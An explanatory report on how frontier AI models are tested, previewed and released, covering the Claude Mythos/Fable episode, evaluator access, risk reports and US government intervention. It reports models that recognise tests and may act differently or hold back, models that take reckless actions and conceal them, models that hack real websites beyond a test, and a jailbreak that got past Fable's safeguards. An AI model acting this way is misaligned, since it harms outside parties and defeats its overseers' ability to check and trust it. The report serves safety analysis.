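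This is good evidence that a result from one Nova checkpoint doesn't automatically apply to the next, but weaker evidence that the collaboration made Nova safer. Nova also improved on Amazon's separate internal tests, but Dupuy and colleagues acknowledge that other work contributed. They worked for Amazon and Chatterbox, which both had an interest in a good result. Red Hat notes that the tests covered only jailbreaks and refusals, so they provide little evidence about whether a later checkpoint became better at hacking or biology. Dupuy and colleagues also don't identify which checkpoints Forge subscribers used during the previews of Pro and Omni.

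### When developers test again

Testing every checkpoint for every danger would be too expensive, especially when a test needs hundreds of human participants. Developers therefore set rules for when a model needs a new assessment.

Amazon promises a safety evaluation before a major update that could materially improve a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more detailed. It covers new frontier models that the company plans to release and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning or significant new features, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from one below its "High" danger threshold are an exception, and ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless the company has reason to believe that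 their capabilities have increased significantly.

Under both companies' rules, a developer may need to test a model to learn whether its capabilities have increased enough to require a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements, partly addresses this problem. OpenAI may run quick "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, then decide whether the model needs a fuller assessment. Every six months, it also checks whether to update the safety report on its most capable models subject to EU rules. OpenAI can skip the update if the model has not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one within a month.

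Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it recognizes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

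Testing on a fixed schedule catches gradual changes that no single update would reveal, but it can encourage rushed work. Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external deployment and has a separate rule for later versions. On a plain reading, a preview for outside customers would be an external deployment. Google published version 3.1 in April 2026.

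These rules cover when to assess a model, but they don't give customers an easy way to confirm that they are using the version the developer tested. A developer could help by publishing an identifier for each tested version, listing later changes, and repeating a short set of tests on the released product.

A developer may also change its assessment as it gathers more evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said recent tests of an unreleased model, Astra, meant the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model did meet that threshold.

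Some tests must now be run before a developer's own staff use a model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI paused its largest planned round of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, and began preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*. It also added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

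### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators need enough time to design tests, fix mistakes and repeat failed runs. Charnock and colleagues note that, under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a week is usually only long enough to find obvious problems.

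Evaluators also need a version without refusal training or filters, since safeguards can hide a model's abilities, as METR warned about Nova Premier. They then need the finished product to test whether the safeguards work.

Information about training helps evaluators decide what to focus on. For example, if a developer trained a model on a large amount of virology data, evaluators can spend more time on biology. The system prompt and the list of available tools show which product the results apply to.

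Charnock and colleagues combine these needs into three proposed access levels. Each level includes the access in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, read its reasoning, test several checkpoints, use versions without refusal training, and turn filters off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, safeguards, and basic statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
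| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it selects words, and see word probabilities and filter decisions | Detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | View and change its internal activity, and examine the filters directly | Detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal reports and test transcripts | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains, or when release depends on the result |

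With access to several checkpoints of a preview model, evaluators can start early and then check whether their main findings still apply to the release candidate. Fine-tuning matters for Nova Forge because an evaluator with only AL1 access could miss what a customer could train the model to do. METR's review of Nova 2 Lite, which relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, appears to fall short even of AL1.

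An evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and using confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full AL3-style model access on a closed model. However, they based their levels on public information, and developers may have privately given some evaluators more access.

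OpenAI tried a more open approach in December 2024, when *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to study its next frontier models. They could build new evaluations or create controlled demonstrations of serious harm that earlier models could not have caused. OpenAI described the program as an addition to its formal testing. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, and the program's page does not announce another round.

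As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's later outside testing involved selected organizations more than open applications. Charnock and colleagues cite evaluations in 2025 that gave outsiders more time and access to models' reasoning. OpenAI also assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and gave government testers several versions of its filters. These arrangements gave specialists deeper access, but an open call lets researchers propose risks that a developer would not have thought to ask about.

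### Models that recognize a test

Testing the right version may still give a misleading result if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. It introduces a tool that measures this ability and shows how easily models can identify particular benchmarks as tests.

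Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed awareness of a test in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such figures as lower bounds, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

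Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some test scenarios when its expressions of this awareness were suppressed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who changed how often models took covert actions by adding such thoughts to their reasoning or removing them. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

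*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, either in a single exchange or while they controlled a simulated robot. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of single exchanges and 6 percent of robot-control episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. This correlation does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a test, then poured a hazardous liquid anyway.

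Evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret improvements between checkpoints. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced models' covert behavior but also made them more aware of their situation. A later checkpoint with a better score may therefore be safer, better at recognizing the test, or both.

When a model recognizes a test, some results become less reliable than others. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the ability, whether or not it recognized the test. A low score is less certain because the model may have held back. Good behavior is the least certain result because a model that recognizes a test may behave worse with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment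 because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

A possible remedy is to change the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it were serving real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who did this with a model they had trained to behave differently during tests. Outside evaluators would need AL3 access to do the same.

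### An example: new tools after a preview

Suppose a developer offers approved customers a preview model that answers in text, has no tools and can write up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The developer investigates any model that solves at least 20 of 40 practice hacking challenges. The preview model solves 8 and refuses 97 percent of harmful requests, so the developer approves it.

Three months later, the developer prepares a general release with the same weights. The model can now run code and browse the web, and its reasoning limit is 100,000 tokens. The testers review each earlier result:

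1. **Hacking:** The old score no longer applies. The preview model had to guess what a command would do, but the new version can run it, read the error and try again. The testers repeat all 40 challenges with the new tools and limit, and the model solves 23.
2. **Refusals:** The 97 percent figure is still useful for simple questions, although the testers should repeat a sample with the longer reasoning limit. They also need new tests for harmful tasks spread over many steps and for malicious instructions hidden in web pages.
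3. **Filters:** The old filter checked only the model's final answer. The model can now cause harm by running a command before it answers, so the developer needs to check commands too and test whether this works.

The developer can no longer rely on the preview result, although the score of 23 doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Experts should test the model on realistic networks, and the developer should strengthen the safeguards if necessary. Preview customers can keep using the version without tools in the meantime.

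OpenAI's framework would probably require a new assessment because the tools are a significant new feature. Amazon's would require one if Amazon considered the change a major update. Anthropic's policy would require a separate published analysis only if Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analyzed. Otherwise, the analysis could wait for the next regular risk report.

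The developer could have found the problem before the preview by giving the model tools and a long reasoning limit in the first test, even though preview customers would have neither.

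## Claude Mythos Preview and the move to wider release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, with no plan to make the model generally available, although developers usually expect to follow a preview with a general release of the same model. The model was so good at breaking into software that the company gave it only to organizations that would use it for defense. Two months later, Anthropic released a successor to the public with extra safeguards and kept a less restricted version for approved users.

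### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general strength in programming and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

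Anthropic gave three examples, all of which developers had fixed by then:

- OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

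The Linux example best explains why Anthropic restricted access. A single flaw often does limited damage, and few people have the expertise to combine several into a working attack. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview found nearly all of the vulnerabilities, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering. An attacker with the same model would therefore need much less skill. By comparison, Nova 2 Lite found a memory flaw in a practice challenge but could not turn it into an attack.

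Outsiders could check only a small part of this evidence in April, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it.

### What Anthropic concluded about the model's behavior

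Anthropic also examined whether Mythos Preview might cause harm that no user had asked for. After an alignment review, it began using an early version internally on February 24. In the system card, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that likely posed "the greatest alignment-related risk".

A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and Anthropic's staff gave Claude Mythos Preview more freedom and checked on it less often than they did with earlier models. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage describing rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In a few of these cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to hide what they had done.

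Anthropic published a separate risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the day of the announcement. The company rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued harmful goals.

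That argument depends on the tests behind it, which can be less reliable when a model detects that it is being tested. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified that its red team had checked the monitoring system by attacking one key component, not the whole system.

Anthropic restricted the model mainly because people could misuse it. The company considered the risk from the model's own behavior very low, but it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop a malicious user from using the model to attack someone else's software.

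### How Project Glasswing chose organizations

Anthropic shared the model through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud providers AWS, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

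On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 organizations and announced about 150 more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new organizations, so outsiders cannot check most of its choices.

Anthropic said it looked for organizations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The second group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organizations. Many were vendors whose code other organizations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

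Amazon charged Nova Forge subscribers for early access, but Anthropic covered much of the cost for its participants by committing up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic limited the model to program participants on every platform, so a Bedrock account alone did not provide access. AWS both distributed the model and used it to check its own software.

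### What participants found and fixed

Anthropic expected participants to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems. Some had started several weeks before the announcement. They shared methods with one another and worked with outside specialists to sort through the results.

By June 2, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 per partner. Anthropic did not say in that announcement how many they had fixed. Finding flaws was no longer the slowest step. People had to confirm that each one was real, report it privately to the code's maintainers, and write a patch, which users then had to install. Many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it.

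A long list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is itself a danger, since anyone who steals it gets ready targets. The shortage of people to fix flaws is probably worst in open-source projects. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, far less than the $100 million it set aside for using the model. By June, it planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

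Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. The restricted preview could give defenders a head start, but it could not permanently keep such capabilities from attackers.

### One model, two versions

On June 9, Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public (Nolan, 2026). It offered the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

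| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | The general public | Approved users, at first mainly Glasswing participants |
| Safeguards | Classifiers that block high-risk requests or pass them to a weaker model | Some safeguards lifted |
| Price per million tokens | $10 for input, $50 for output | The same |

When one of these filters flags a request, Fable's user may get a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos Preview was dangerous because its unusual skill made its zero-day work possible, so passing a request to a less capable model removes much of the added risk while still giving an honest user some help.

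ForkLog reported that Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview within Glasswing but still had some restrictions. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Apple was among the organizations that could move to Mythos 5. Anthropic had said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it kept to that, but the public now had a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5.

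Both versions cost 40 percent as much as Mythos Preview. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes that they still cost twice as much as Opus 4.8.

### Why Anthropic considered wider release acceptable

A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards", which it had not yet built. As far as it knew, no other developer had built them either. The difficulty was making the safeguards both strong and precise.

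Anthropic's explanation on June 9 suggests that it accepted less precise safeguards. It had set them conservatively to release the model "safely and quickly", according to ForkLog. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public* reported that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

This is a reasonable compromise. If developers cannot yet tell attackers from defenders, they can block both in the most dangerous areas and send the defenders to a vetted program. Anthropic had also planned to first introduce the new safeguards on an Opus model, where mistakes would matter less, and released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 before Fable.

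The 5 percent figure is limited evidence of how well the compromise worked, though. It measures how often the safeguards interrupt users, not how often a determined attacker gets past them. It is also an average across all users, so the rate could be much higher for people working in security or biology. If 6 of every 100 sessions involved those fields, the safeguards could interrupt 4 of those 6 and still trigger in only 4 percent of all sessions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Fable passed a sometimes "comically" broad range of biology questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also restricted advanced machine learning work that could help rivals train frontier models.

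The safeguards also have to keep working after launch. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary. A company that relies on classifiers to make a model safe for the public needs to find such failures much sooner.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay between April and June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until June 22, because it lacked the computing capacity to offer it to all subscribers indefinitely. It might also have lacked the capacity for a wide release in April. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed delaying Mythos among the safety decisions that had hurt the company commercially, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Safety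 and limited capacity could both have contributed to the delay, so the capacity limits do not show that Anthropic's stated concern was insincere.

### When the safeguards come off

Vetting Mythos 5's users does not control what the model does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

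The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards used on Fable 5 were off, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its findings on August 4 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

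The institute was among the most trustworthy users Anthropic could find, and it had not asked for this behavior. The 21 percent rate comes from one difficult hacking exercise, so it does not predict how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary security work. But a company testing its own network with the model would create similar conditions, with hacking tools, a hard goal and a connection to the outside world. The company therefore needs technical limits on what the model can reach, as well as permission to use it.

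### Access by application

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, more than Glasswing could serve. On October 6, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use models with less restrictive classifiers.

The program now has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that fits their work. Every tier included Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 at the time of the announcement, and Anthropic said it would add new models. Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access. In the spring, Anthropic had mostly picked organizations for the software they maintained, but now security teams outside Glasswing can also apply.

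As of early December 2026, the public uses Fable, now at version 5.2, while approved users can get Mythos with fewer safeguards. This arrangement has been in place since June, except from June 12 to July 1, when both models were withdrawn under a government order. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos for certain biomedical work by the end of 2026, but the October announcement covers only security.

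### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report also covers Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic intended only for internal use.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic considered its models unlikely to be good at acting harmfully without showing it in their reasoning or actions. It also thought that testing would probably have revealed widespread misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably catch a dangerous attempt. Together these claims supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

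Mowshowitz doubted the claim about monitoring. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when it reviewed old records after a security failure at OpenAI. He argued that if its staff could miss that, they might miss other misbehavior.

METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version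 made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is much weaker support than the shared word "low" implies. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance may not apply to the next model. Capabilities can change quickly. Anthropic reported scores of 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for Model 2 on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers.

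METR's review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers say its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. The section they reviewed is about models that misbehave on their own, so it does not address whether Fable's classifiers stop human attackers. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic had left cyber risks out of the report's core threat models, given that these risks were the reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

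Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the review. On October 15, five days before the review came out, the company had announced closer cooperation with METR. Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

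METR had extensive private data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

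## Government access and intervention before release

When Amazon launched Nova Forge in December 2025, it could decide for itself when customers got its new models. By the following summer, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. Officials relied on testing agreements, an executive order, export controls and direct requests rather than a new law from Congress.

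### Testing agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main unit for testing AI models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but Amazon is not among the five.

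The May agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release. Developers may give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements, as publicly described, do not let CAISI block a release.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The administration had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that companies give the government their safety test results on its first day in office. Officials became more worried about advanced models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

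### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

First, they had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

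Second, they had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as running before public release. If a developer plans a gated preview for September 1 and general availability for October 1, the government could have the model from August 2, 60 days before the public gets it.

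A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, roughly the minimum appropriate for most outside evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer much less.

The order sets no penalty for refusing to take part. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

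CAISI has a secondary role in this design, because the NSA decides which models qualify and the Commerce Department is one of several bodies that agencies consult. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of that report described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

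### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers testing Fable that week found a jailbreak that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reports that he was one of several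 technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported conflicting accounts of Friday, June 12. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and named only an unspecified "national security threat". According to GDN Online, White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

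Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The company needed government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", the restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

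The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched.

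### The changed safeguards and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99 percent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

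Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had never been very dangerous. In its view, the Amazon technique unlocked only something that Fable's safeguards blocked as a precaution, not the dangerous abilities they were meant to guard against. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

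Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the comparison with other models is strong evidence if accurate. Blocking a technique in Fable does little to stop an attacker who can get the same result from a weaker model that is already public. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's findings are not public, so outsiders can't see whether it had reservations or tested attacks that Amazon had not tried.

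Beyond this one technique, the government may have worried that if Amazon could get past the safeguards within days, someone else might find a way to reach the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, but conceded that probably no model can resist every attack.

Developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

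- **Capability gain:** how much more the user can do than with existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks the technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. The developer wrote the scale after the incident, so it can't be used to settle whether the government overreacted, but a shared scale would give both sides more specific terms for future disputes.

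Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help the evaluators. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for testing, and contribute computing power for joint research. The company wants Congress or regulators to turn such practices into binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

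### Amazon's four roles

Amazon was involved in this episode in four ways, and its interests conflicted.

| Role | What Amazon did | Its interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Put at least $13 billion into Anthropic | Loses if Anthropic's business suffers |
| Cloud distributor | Sold access to Fable through Bedrock | Loses sales during a withdrawal, but also needs the models it sells to be safe |
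| Tester | Looked for ways around Fable's safeguards | Benefits from finding real weaknesses |
| Rival developer | Built the Nova models | Could gain customers if a competitor's model disappears |

Amazon had much to lose as an investor and distributor, and Nova was a weak substitute for Fable, so its interests don't support the simple explanation that it sabotaged a competitor. Amazon also reported the flaw to Anthropic before Jassy spoke to officials. Nobody outside the company knows whether he expected export controls to follow. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

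The conflict of interest still matters because a developer may be less willing to let a company test its models if that company is a competitor that can call the Treasury secretary. A formal reporting channel, with a deadline for the developer to respond, would reduce this problem. In June, a serious decision depended partly on what Jassy happened to mention on an unrelated call.

Amazon stayed involved in testing afterward. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that its AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, she said the most important aim was to keep attackers from using the model for "deep vulnerability research".

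### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 13, The Information reported that a US official thought the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies. Less than two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

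OpenAI began the preview on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI had its own concerns about the model's cyber capabilities but evidently did not think they required a gated preview.

Only organizations that OpenAI invited could take part, and each needed an OpenAI account representative. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, there was no application or waitlist. Individuals could not join, and the models were not in ChatGPT. Even security professionals OpenAI had already vetted for its cyber program did not qualify automatically.

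OpenAI described the participants as organizations whose involvement it had "shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had approved the first customers. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent over names and the government gave feedback. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said what happened when officials objected to a name, so it is unclear whether this amounted to approval.

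The preview also gave OpenAI time to study its safeguards. It had already used more than 700,000 computing hours on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned two more weeks of manual testing. Customers could show OpenAI whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. But a small group of approved organizations could reveal little about how well the safeguards would hold up against determined attackers, so OpenAI relied on its red teams for that.

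OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. But it accepted the process as the quickest route to a wider release while officials worked out a repeatable one. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and GPT-5.6 became generally available the next day.

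The government treated the two companies quite differently.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| What it used | A legal order, with possible civil and criminal penalties | A request |
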